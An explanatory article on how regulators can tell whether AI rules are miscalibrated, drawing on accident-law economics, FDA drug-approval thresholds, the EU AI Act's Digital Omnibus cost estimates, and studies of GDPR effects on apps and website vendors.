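# How Regulators Can Tell Whether AI Rules Are Too Strict or Too Lax After Enactment

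## What it means for an AI rule to be too strict or too lax

Governments have begun to pass laws on artificial intelligence, and they write most of the obligations before anyone has seen them at work. Lawmakers decide in advance which systems need checks, what records companies must keep and which uses to ban, and some of those choices turn out badly. A rule is too strict when it blocks or burdens systems that people would be better off having, and too lax when it lets through systems that it ought to stop. In either case the rule is miscalibrated, meaning that it is stricter or laxer than the rule that would give the lowest total of harm and cost. Recalibration means changing a rule after enactment because of evidence about how strict it should be. A signal is an observable fact, such as the number of accidents or the amount companies spend, that may show that a rule needs recalibration.

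The European Union published the first comprehensive law of this kind, the AI Act, in July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains with examples. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. It permits high-risk systems but makes companies keep detailed records on them. These are systems that work in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit scoring, or that form a safety part of a regulated product. The Act imposes transparency duties on limited-risk systems and does not regulate the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into many products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026, most of the bans applied from February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models from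 August 2025 and most other rules from August 2026. The high-risk rules come last, in December 2027 and August 2028, because the EU postponed them in its first amendment of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Colorado's legislature also rewrote its AI law before the law applied.

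### Harm plus cost

Suppose that s measures how strict a rule is. Let H(s) be the harm that still happens under the rule, and C(s) everything that people give up because of it, including the value of products that never reach the market. The total loss is L(s) = H(s) + C(s). Harm falls as the rule tightens and cost rises, so the lowest total lies where one more step of strictness prevents exactly as much harm as it costs (in calculus, where −H′(s) = C′(s)). Take an invented case with three possible rules and all amounts in millions of euros a year:

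| Rule | Harm | Cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Middle | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Strict | 50 | 55 | 105 |

Moving from the loose rule to the middle one prevents harm worth 40 and adds 20 in costs. Moving from the middle rule to the strict one prevents harm worth another 10 but adds 25 in costs. The middle rule is therefore best, but an official who looked only at incidents would choose the strict rule, and one who looked only at costs would choose the loose one.

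The model comes from the economics of accident law, where the level of care people take corresponds to the strictness of a rule. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% if the person responsible takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care has the lowest total, so society accepts some accidents that more care would have prevented.

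A single incident is therefore poor evidence that a rule is too lax. Even at the best setting in the table above, harm is still 60. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports a similar argument by Carpenter and Ting, who studied mistakes by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argue that withdrawing a drug does not necessarily mean the agency was wrong to approve it, if nobody could have detected the side effect at the time. A lack of incidents is likewise poor evidence that a rule is strict enough. Harm in the model is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster causing 60,000 of harm also comes to 60, yet the incident log would be empty in 999 years out of 1,000.

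A harder problem is that a regulator sees only one row of the table, the one for the rule in force, with harm of 60 and cost of 30. The regulator cannot tell from those two numbers whether the rows above and below are better or worse. To judge the rule, someone has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule or under a different one. For the EU's high-risk obligations, even that one row is still a forecast, because they do not apply until December 2027.

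Some objections to the model concern which costs and benefits it counts. Shavell leaves out who bears the losses, arguing that taxes and transfers can correct the distribution, but concedes that if they do not, the choice of rule may have to take it into account. This concession matters a lot for AI, because a bad hiring tool harms rejected applicants while companies bear the cost of the rule, and it is hard to think of a tax that would even out the losses between them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) goes further and calls the opposition between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. If that is right, a stricter rule does not necessarily cost more, and the best rule may be stricter than a model with steadily rising costs would suggest.

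Whether a rule is too lax also depends on how many systems are in use. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that people choose how often to do a risky thing as well as how carefully to do it. A negligence rule checks only the care, so people do the risky thing too often. An AI law that sets requirements for each system has the same gap. Every system might meet a sensible standard while total harm rises because companies deploy ten times as many.

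Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to an epidemic, where a lockdown does the most good before anyone has good data. They argue that if failures spread from system to system, the losses from waiting multiply while the losses from acting early only add up, so delay can be orders of magnitude worse. On this view, H depends on when a rule arrives as well as on how strict it is, and a regulator who waits for solid figures may find that the less burdensome options are gone. The argument applies only to AI systems that are sufficiently interconnected, and Kolt and colleagues leave it to later work to establish which ones are.

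### Which error people notice

Someone injured by an unsafe product can be identified and may well have a lawyer, but nobody can name the person who would have been helped by a product that no company built. Writers on drug approval have argued over this asymmetry for decades. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* defines a Type I error as approving a drug that does not work or is not safe, and a Type II error as refusing a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary for a free-market foundation, argues that the FDA leans towards refusal because newspapers write about the victims of bad approvals, while the victims of refusals lie in "an invisible graveyard".

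Thalidomide is the most famous example of visible harm from a drug. It left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities and convinced governments that they needed stricter testing. In 1962 the US began to require proof that a drug works before sale. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a one-sided essay in favor of faster approval, cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that the requirement had sharply slowed new drugs without any measurable gain in safety. The essay also cites a method that anyone can use. In 1974 Wardell compared the US with other developed countries, found that new drugs arrived later in the US, and called the difference the "drug lag". Using other countries as the counterfactual let researchers count part of the invisible graveyard, the people who die because a drug is delayed.

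The bias also affects procedure. *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* describes the paperwork that national authorities and sponsors required of the COPCOV drug trial. It traces this paperwork to narrow definitions of risk that centred on reputation and finance and gave little weight to the risk of doing nothing.

The FDA may lean towards strictness, but that doesn't mean AI regulators do. The political scientist Heimann, whose work *When Public Health Goes Wrong* also discusses, separates errors of commission, where an agency does the wrong thing, from errors of omission, where it fails to act. An idle drug regulator is strict because a new drug stays off the market until the agency acts, whereas an idle AI regulator is lax because most AI systems are lawful until somebody acts against them. Harm from AI can also be as hard to see as the absence of a product that never reached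 the market. The European Commission justifies the AI Act partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so a job applicant may have no way to establish that a system treated them unfairly. Companies that pay for compliance are easy to identify and quick to complain, although companies that never started are not.

### The drug-approval calculation

Drug approval is also where researchers have come closest to computing how strict a rule should be. A trial compares patients given the new drug with patients given a placebo or the existing treatment, and the difference between the groups is turned into a score. By convention, the drug passes if its score exceeds 1.96, which a useless drug would do 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which cutoff would minimize the expected loss of health.

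They put a number on the harm from each mistake. Approving a useless drug with side effects does harm c₁ to each patient with the disease, and refusing a drug that works does harm c₂ to each. They also counted two harms from the trial itself. Participants may take a useless drug, and every extra participant delays a good drug for everyone else. For c₂ they used the severity of the disease, which they calculated from 2010 US data by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same formula, applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment, gave c₁ = 0.07 for all drugs. They assumed a 50% chance that any drug works and solved for the cutoff and trial size that minimise the expected total harm.

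The best cutoff is D/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/D, where D is the average score a working drug would reach in a trial of that size, c₁ is the harm of approving a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm of refusing a working one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is halfway between the average score of a useless drug, which is zero, and that of a working one. The cutoff drops as refusing a working drug becomes more harmful relative to approving a useless one. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is about ten times c₁ and D is about 2.8, so the cutoff is roughly 0.6, and about 28% of useless drugs would pass.

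| Disease | Severity (c₂) | US patients (thousands) | Best rate of passing useless drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 290 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185 | 8.1% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 140 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23,695 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3,710 | 1.2% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 diseases. The conventional 2.5% was too strict for 20 of them and too lax for the other five, which were diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also calculated what kind of disease the convention would be right for. With a trial that detects 90% of working drugs, it would be a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any on their list. The journal version, published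 under the same title by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The precision of these figures is a little deceptive. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best Type I error rate jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. If the chance is 10%, their formulas give about 4%, not far from the convention they criticise. The verdict on the FDA therefore depends heavily on what share of the drugs that reach a trial work, which the calculation assumes and does not measure. The finding that no single cutoff suits every disease still holds, since it appears even with the same assumptions for all of them. The practice has been slow to change. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial data with prior estimates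 of this kind, but the first design approach in it was still calibration to the Type I error rate. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, noted this without enthusiasm.

Whether an AI rule is too strict or too lax depends on the use it governs. The same obligation may be excessive for a tool that ranks job adverts and too weak for one that steers a surgical robot. The AI Act's levels of risk are a rough attempt to allow for this. They are rough because no one has a table of how severe the harms from different AI uses are, and because the Act's obligations apply across the whole market, which leaves no control group. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU can change the list of high-risk uses, but that the Act does not specify what information would justify adding or removing one. They think this vagueness has advantages because it leaves regulators room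 to respond to unforeseen developments.

### Faults that look like strictness

A rule can produce too much harm or too much cost even when its level of strictness is right. Weak enforcement is the clearest example. Suppose the middle of the three invented rules is in force, but half of all companies ignore it and carry on as they would under the loose rule. Harm is then 80 and cost is 20, for a total of 100. An official who sees harm of 80 may well conclude that the rule is too lax and replace it with the strict one. If half the companies ignore that rule too, harm falls only to 75, cost rises to 32.5 and the total rises to 107.5. Making every company follow the middle rule would have lowered the total to 90.

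Unclear wording can make the same rule too strict for one company and too lax for another. For example, lawyers for a company that sells software for suggesting shift rotas may be unable to tell whether this counts as managing workers, which would put it in the high-risk category. A cautious company pays for full compliance that lawmakers may never have intended, while a less cautious competitor does nothing and may be breaking the law. The solution is to rewrite the wording or publish guidance on it.

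Missing standards have been the most important form of this problem in Europe so far. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that gives any company that follows it a presumption of compliance with an EU law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and then missed a second deadline in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models by then. Without a standard, each company has to pay to work out for itself what the AI Act requires, so its costs go up although its obligations have not changed.

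The EU gave the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and postponement is a sensible remedy for that problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the problem is instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendment left those demands in place. If missing standards were the problem, the cost of complying should fall noticeably once the remaining standards appear. If it stays high after that, Raposo's case becomes much stronger, though whether the cost is *too* high would still depend on how much harm the rules prevent.

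## Compliance costs: how they are estimated and what they show

Compliance cost is what a regulated firm spends only because the rule exists. Nearly every published figure for AI rules is a forecast, even though firms keep accounts and have reason to tell officials what a law costs them. No company can yet report what it spent in a year of meeting the EU's high-risk obligations, and the lawmakers who amended the AI Act in 2026 had only estimates to work from. Some of the assumptions behind those estimates are much weaker than others.

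### Hours, wages, firms and frequency

Officials estimate the annual cost of a paperwork requirement by multiplying the hours it takes each time, the hourly wage, the number of firms that must do it and the number of times a year each firm does it. They should then subtract the cost of any work the firms would have done without the rule, since that is not a compliance cost.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which came with the proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, estimates the saving from dropping one registration duty. Under the original Act, a company whose system worked in a listed sensitive area had to register it in an EU database even if the company concluded that the system was not high-risk, for instance because it did only preparatory tasks. The Commission put registration at 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per company. The EU has 1.65 million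 companies with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them, or 222,750, use AI. The Commission assumed that a third of those also develop AI, that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems, and that a fifth of that tenth could claim the exemption. That leaves 1,485 companies and a saving of €148,500 a year.

The wage, the number of companies and the share of them using AI come from statistics, while the other inputs are judgments. The Commission's range for the high-risk share is 5% to 15%, so the estimated saving could be 50% lower or higher. The Commission also counts the saving every year, although a company registers itself only once and may have no new system to add the next year.

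None of that matters much at €148,500, but larger estimates rely on the same series of fractions, and it is easy to leave one out. The Commission also proposed simpler paperwork for small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). It counted 38,000 of them, put the share using AI at 41%, and applied the same third and tenth. Those numbers give about 520 companies, but the Commission wrote 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41%. The saving on this item should be about €1 million instead of €2.5 million.

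### Where the €297 million to €433 million comes from

The Commission put the total saving from its AI Act changes at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. These are the items:

| Change | Calculation | Saving (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | 222.75 |
| Postpone the high-risk rules | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | 68–204 |
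| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | 3.7 |
| Simpler paperwork for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | 2.5 |
| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | 0.15 |

AI literacy makes up between half and three quarters of the total. The Act required companies that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. Parliament and the member states added this duty during the negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had no figure for it. In 2025 the Commission proposed that it and national governments encourage training instead.

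The €1,000 figure is a guess. The Commission had surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet some of the Act's requirements early. Of those that answered the question on literacy, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 28% put it higher. The Commission reasoned that the true average must be far lower, because large companies were overrepresented and companies train their staff anyway. Both points are fair, but neither leads to €1,000 in particular. At €500 the saving would be €111 million, and at €2,000 it would be €446 million, more than the top of the range for all five changes together. The count of firms is also uncertain, since it leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which the duty also covered.

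Ending the training duty saves little and loses little if companies would have trained their staff anyway. If the duty made them train more, ending it saves money, but staff lose the training. The Commission also concluded that the duty did not achieve its objective. A duty can cost companies money and still fail if they spend it on box-ticking, but the Commission gave no evidence of what the €1,000 buys.

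### The 34%

In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk obligations would cost providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards were available. To find out how much more they would cost without standards, the European Commission asked the AI Pact signatories. It then estimated an average increase of 34% without showing the calculation, but the following sum reproduces the figure exactly:

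| Expected rise in cost | Share of answers | Value used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% | 80 | 16.0 |
| 50–80% | 13.33% | 65 | 8.7 |
| 20–50% | 26.67% | 35 | 9.3 |
| No figure given | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 34.0 |

The 40% who gave no figure were counted in the average as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is 34 ÷ 0.6, or about 57%, and the estimated saving from postponement rises to between €113 million and €340 million. Even 57% may be low, because a company that expects its costs to double is counted as expecting an 80% increase. The error made the Commission's proposal look less valuable than the Commission's own data implied, so it was probably not deliberate.

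These percentages come from very few companies. The survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses, from a pact with more than 230 pledgers by the European Commission's count. Respondents chose which sections to fill in, and the Commission does not report how many answered this question. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so either 15 or 30 companies must have answered, since 45 would exceed the total. Of these, either nine or 18 gave a figure. If it was nine, one company moving from the lowest bracket to the highest would raise the 57% by five points. These companies are probably not typical either. Firms that volunteer early are likely to understand the Act better than most, while firms with high compliance costs have more reason to fill in a survey about them.

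The saving from postponement is also temporary. It lasts only as long as companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards, and it ends by August 2028, when all the high-risk rules apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission nevertheless treated the saving as permanent. Its headline figure for the whole digital package, which also changes data and cybersecurity law, is €5 billion by 2029. This equals the one-off savings of €1.04 billion plus three full years of recurring savings at their highest, including the €204 million each year. But the Commission also left out part of the relief, because while the rules are on hold, companies can put off the basic cost of €200 million to €600 million a year as well as the extra cost of working without standards.

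The AI Act changes account for only about a quarter of the €5 billion. Most of the rest comes from cookie banners and contracts for data processing services. The German AI Association (2026), a trade body, nonetheless cited the €5 billion in its statement on the AI amendment as a measure of the burden on European AI companies.

### How earlier forecasts compared with real costs

One way to judge a forecast is to compare it with what firms spent after the rule took effect. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, did this in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 environmental and workplace safety rules that had both a forecast by the regulator and a detailed later study of the cost. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)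 and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The economists called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's error bounds or within 25% of the forecast.

The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules. It found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. For EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The totals were too high largely because the rules achieved less than the regulators had expected.

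Incomplete compliance was one reason some rules cost less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues describe OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, where industry spent far less than the forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. The low spending therefore did not show that the standard was inexpensive to meet, and workers got less protection than the agency had planned. Regulators also sometimes misjudged what would have happened without a rule. Forecasts for the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have produced anyway.

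Firms also found cheaper methods. Analysts expected the scrubbers that clean power station smoke to remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers removed about 95%. When the US planned its phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could make the refrigerant HFC-134a on a commercial scale, but a few years later most new American cars had it in their air conditioning. In the most extreme case, a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, officials expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and destroyed three.

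But innovation is not guaranteed. OSHA's lead standard assumed new smelting technology that never arrived, and companies gave their workers respirators instead. Regulators can also leave out costs. Harrington and colleagues cite Fraas and Lutter, who found that in three of five hazardous waste rules the EPA had omitted the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps. The EPA later exempted those items, saving an estimated $200 million.

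Later surveys also mostly find that forecasts were too high, but the average ratio of forecast to actual cost can suggest a bias where there is none. If a regulator forecasts 200 for a rule that costs 100, and 100 for a rule that costs 200, the errors cancel out, yet the average ratio is 1.25. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules to find out what drives the gap between forecast and actual costs. Most of those studies looked at how firms had complied, and only some at what particular steps had cost, so evidence on unit costs was still thin in 2021.

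Forecasts overestimated costs most consistently for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which reward firms for finding cheap solutions. The AI Act mostly prescribes processes and documents, so it is more like the EPA and OSHA rules, for which unit cost estimates could be too high or too low. This literature therefore does not justify cutting every AI cost forecast by a third. The total could still be lower than forecast if fewer systems than expected turn out to be high-risk or if many companies do not comply, but neither would show that the obligations are cheap to meet.

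Delay can also reduce costs. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry spent the two years before the CFC rule looking for substitutes, and that an immediate rule might well have cost about as much as forecast. The EU's postponement could have the same effect if companies use the time to prepare. It will be hard to establish whether they did unless someone records what they spend before December 2027, because the baseline can't be measured afterwards. Regulators seldom collect such records. They have no mandate to check their old forecasts and little incentive, since the result may embarrass them.

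### Estimates for single companies

Estimates of what the AI Act will cost one company vary widely. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, gives €10,000 as the maximum in the Commission's 2021 assessment. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) cites €319,000 from the same assessment and a newer figure of €600,000 for initial costs, including certification and staff. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% on top of development costs. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following the harmonised standards will cost SMEs about €200,000 a year or more.

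These estimates are too far apart to all be measuring the same thing. Much of the gap probably depends on where the company starts, since one that already has a quality management system needs far less than one that has to build it. Some of the figures also appear to share a source. DIGITALEUROPE took its €600,000 from a 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece from industry, cites what appears to be the same study for €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Readers who see both figures may think that two separate studies found high costs.

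Industry cost estimates deserve some extra caution. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 comparison by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, in which the EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below the reported figure to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They warn that the comparison used very aggregated data. The result still fits industry's incentives, because a company that opposes a rule gains nothing by forecasting low costs.

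In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked instead where the effort goes. In September and October 2025, they held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. The sample is small and was chosen for variety, so it cannot be used to estimate averages, but it is more useful for identifying causes. The online bank N26 reported about 90% overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and the risk management rules that German supervisors already apply to banks. Tiplu, which makes medical software, said that human oversight was the only really new requirement for companies in its position.

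Some of those interviewed also described companies that put off compliance until there is an authority to enforce it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* similarly predicts that companies will look for ways to escape as much of the Act as they can while respecting its wording, because compliance is expensive and fines can reach 7% of global revenue. If such behavior is common, average spending will be low for the same reason as in the coke ovens case. Costs could also fall for a better reason. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes a new market in cheap tools that help small companies and individual developers work out what the Act requires. An official who sees compliance costs fall after 2027 will need to know which of the two is happening.

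### What a cost figure can decide

Cost data are most useful when two ways of regulating protect people equally well and one is cheaper. If N26 is right about the 90% overlap, a single assessment that satisfied both sets of rules would cut its costs without reducing protection. In the previous section's model, C falls and H stays the same, so nobody has to put a value on H. This holds only if the two assessments check the same things. A bank's risk management protects the bank, while a discrimination check protects loan applicants, so a 90% overlap in the paperwork may still leave out the part that matters to applicants.

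Cost estimates also show how much heavier the burden is for small companies. An annual cost of €300,000 is 30% of revenue for a company that earns €1 million and 0.03% for one that earns €1 billion. DIGITALEUROPE says that €600,000 would equal 30% to 40% of an SME's profit, which implies a profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. Many startups have no profit at all. The German AI Association says that a single funding round can push a company over the SME limit, so that it immediately loses its simplified treatment. The Commission's remedy for small mid-caps saves them about €2,000 per high-risk system, which is less than 1% of the cost if the industry's €300,000 estimate is roughly right. Training costs, by contrast, grow with the number of staff, so relief for small firms makes more sense for documentation than for AI literacy.

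A cost figure can also show how much good a rule would have to do to pay for itself. The registration duty costs companies €148,500 a year in total. If the public register led someone to discover one wrongly exempted hiring tool a year, and the tool had cost 150 applicants €1,000 each, the duty would have paid for itself. That is a low bar, so the duty may be well worth its cost. Jungheinrich, a maker of forklift trucks, told Hacker and colleagues that it would rather register its systems than keep up 20 or 50 documents, which it called far worse. The Commission proposed to scrap registration for exempted systems but still require companies to document their assessments.

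This kind of calculation works for registration because the cost is tiny, but it doesn't settle whether the postponement is worthwhile. If the delay saves €113 million to €340 million a year, it is worthwhile only if the high-risk rules would have prevented less harm than that in the same period. The Commission did not estimate that harm. It made no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, although Niestadt notes that EU guidelines call for one whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. In the working document, the Commission accepted that the delay could hold back the protection of fundamental rights, weighed this against the risk that the rules would be unworkable or extremely costly, and called the delay proportionate.

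## Market exit, delayed launches and products never made

Compliance cost figures cover the companies that stay in a market and comply. A company that gives up on the market spends nothing on compliance, and cost surveys don't record what its customers lose, even though that loss is part of the rule's burden.

Companies can give up in several ways. They can leave a country altogether, or stay and withdraw one product, as some makers of medical devices did after the EU tightened its rules on them. They can launch a product later in one place than in others, or decide not to make it at all. Each of these needs its own kind of evidence:

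| Event | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company leaves | Business registers and announcements | Companies also leave because they fail |
| A company withdraws a product | Repeated counts of what is on sale | The shop may have removed it |
| A launch comes late | Launch dates in different countries | The company may have had other reasons to wait |
| A company never makes the product | Fall in the number of new products, surveys of developers | There is nothing to count |

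A product that nobody starts leaves no record, so researchers have to use the drop in new launches to estimate how many such products there are. Surveys identify a few, but only from developers still in business.

### Apps before and after the GDPR

The best-known attempt concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect on 25 May 2018, restricted what companies could do with personal data, and allowed fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store publishes no catalogue, so they started from a list of apps, added the apps the store suggested as similar to each one, and repeated this until only newly launched apps turned up. They checked every app once a quarter.

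About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until the third quarter of 2017. In the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 disappeared. The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to 1.9 million a year later.

New apps were harder to count. The economists often found an app several quarters after its launch, so apps from late 2018 had had less time to be found than apps from 2016, and entry would have seemed to fall even if it had been steady. To avoid this, they compared groups of apps at the same age. They regressed the logarithm of the number of apps on the group's age and whether it came after the GDPR. The coefficient for coming after the GDPR was −0.639, which implies that entry fell by 47.2% (e^−0.639 = 0.528). They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the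 new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it.

How much users lost depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can, higher costs keep out only the apps that few people would have used, but otherwise they keep out popular and unpopular apps in equal proportion. Entry fell by 47.2% and new apps' share of usage fell by 45.3%, so the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. These slightly smaller declines suggest that developers have some foresight.

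To estimate the loss to users, Janßen and colleagues first measured how readily people replace one app with another. Their measure, σ, would be 0 if apps were no closer substitutes for each other than for having no new app, and 1 if they were interchangeable. They estimated it at 0.36. They then simulated deleting a random 47.2% of the apps in the Play Store as of the second quarter of 2017 and calculated the consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Across 500 simulations, it fell by an average of 32%, from $45.0 billion a quarter to $30.6 billion. As a rough check, the share of the surplus that remains is about the share of apps that remains, raised to the power 1 − σ. This gives 0.528^0.64, or 0.66, a fall of about 34%.

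The 32% loss is a long-run estimate for when every app on sale dates from after the GDPR, and it is sensitive to the assumptions. If σ were 0.75, the loss would be about 13%. If developers could predict an app's quality slightly, with the correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual quality that the installation figures imply, the loss would be 17.5%. Because even this weak correlation nearly halves the estimate, 32% is probably near the top of the plausible range.

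### What the lost apps were worth

The apps that left the market around the time of the GDPR were probably a small loss to users, since they had only 3.3% of total usage. Some of the exits were also what lawmakers wanted, because many of these apps relied on personal data. Of the apps that requested at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that requested none.

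The objection is weaker for the apps that never appeared. About 50% of new apps requested a sensitive permission before the GDPR, and about 44% did afterwards. Because entry fell by 47.2%, for every 100 new apps before the GDPR there were about 53 afterwards, of which 23 requested such a permission and 30 did not. The number that requested nothing sensitive therefore fell by about 40%, from 50 to 30, although these apps posed less of a privacy problem.

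Janßen and colleagues also tried to estimate the dollar value of the gain in privacy. Earlier studies valued one fewer sensitive permission at $0.25 to $2.50 a year. The average app requested 0.1 fewer after the GDPR, and people use about 45 apps, so the gain is between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, against a loss of surplus of $28.74. But if surplus fell by 17.5% and not 32%, the loss is about $15.75, which is not far above the top of the privacy range. Janßen and colleagues have little confidence in the dollar amounts, because they had no good way to estimate how users respond to prices. Counting permissions also leaves out other benefits of the GDPR, such as the right to make a company erase your data. The economists are right to be reluctant to judge the law on these results alone.

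A more damaging objection is that Google removed many of the apps itself. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) points to a cleanup of outdated apps that Google announced in December 2017. The number of apps dropped by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect on 25 May, and by another half a million by the end of April. A second drop, of about 750,000, began on 19 May and lasted until October. Janßen and colleagues checked only once a quarter, so they could not tell the April losses from those after the GDPR took effect. They considered other changes in Google's policies but dismissed them as too early or too late. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

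Janßen and colleagues looked for apps that the GDPR did not affect and found none. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They concluded that the GDPR had affected developers all over the world. The numbers would look the same if Google had been deleting old apps everywhere.

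The evidence for a fall in entry is stronger because new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's cleanup could not have affected. But the GDPR applied to both stores, and a general slowdown in the app business would have affected both, so comparing them cannot separate the law's effect from the slowdown's.

### Websites and their suppliers

The GDPR also affected which suppliers websites chose. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media features. These vendors handle visitors' personal data, so the law gave websites a reason to use fewer of them. Throughout 2018, the researchers used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and record which vendors each site connected to. One week after the GDPR took effect,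 websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, with three quarters of the drop in the two days around the deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall, but they partly persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinized most. Websites' use of these vendors fell by 24% at first and was still 6% lower at the end of the year, while concentration among them rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher.

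There are two plausible explanations for the rebound. Websites' use of vendors had been growing for over a decade, so ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting loss, in which case the GDPR was still reducing vendors' business at the end of 2018. Or websites may have gone back to their old habits because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, in which case the GDPR had largely stopped changing what websites did. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to settle the matter, so they put most weight on their figures for the first week.

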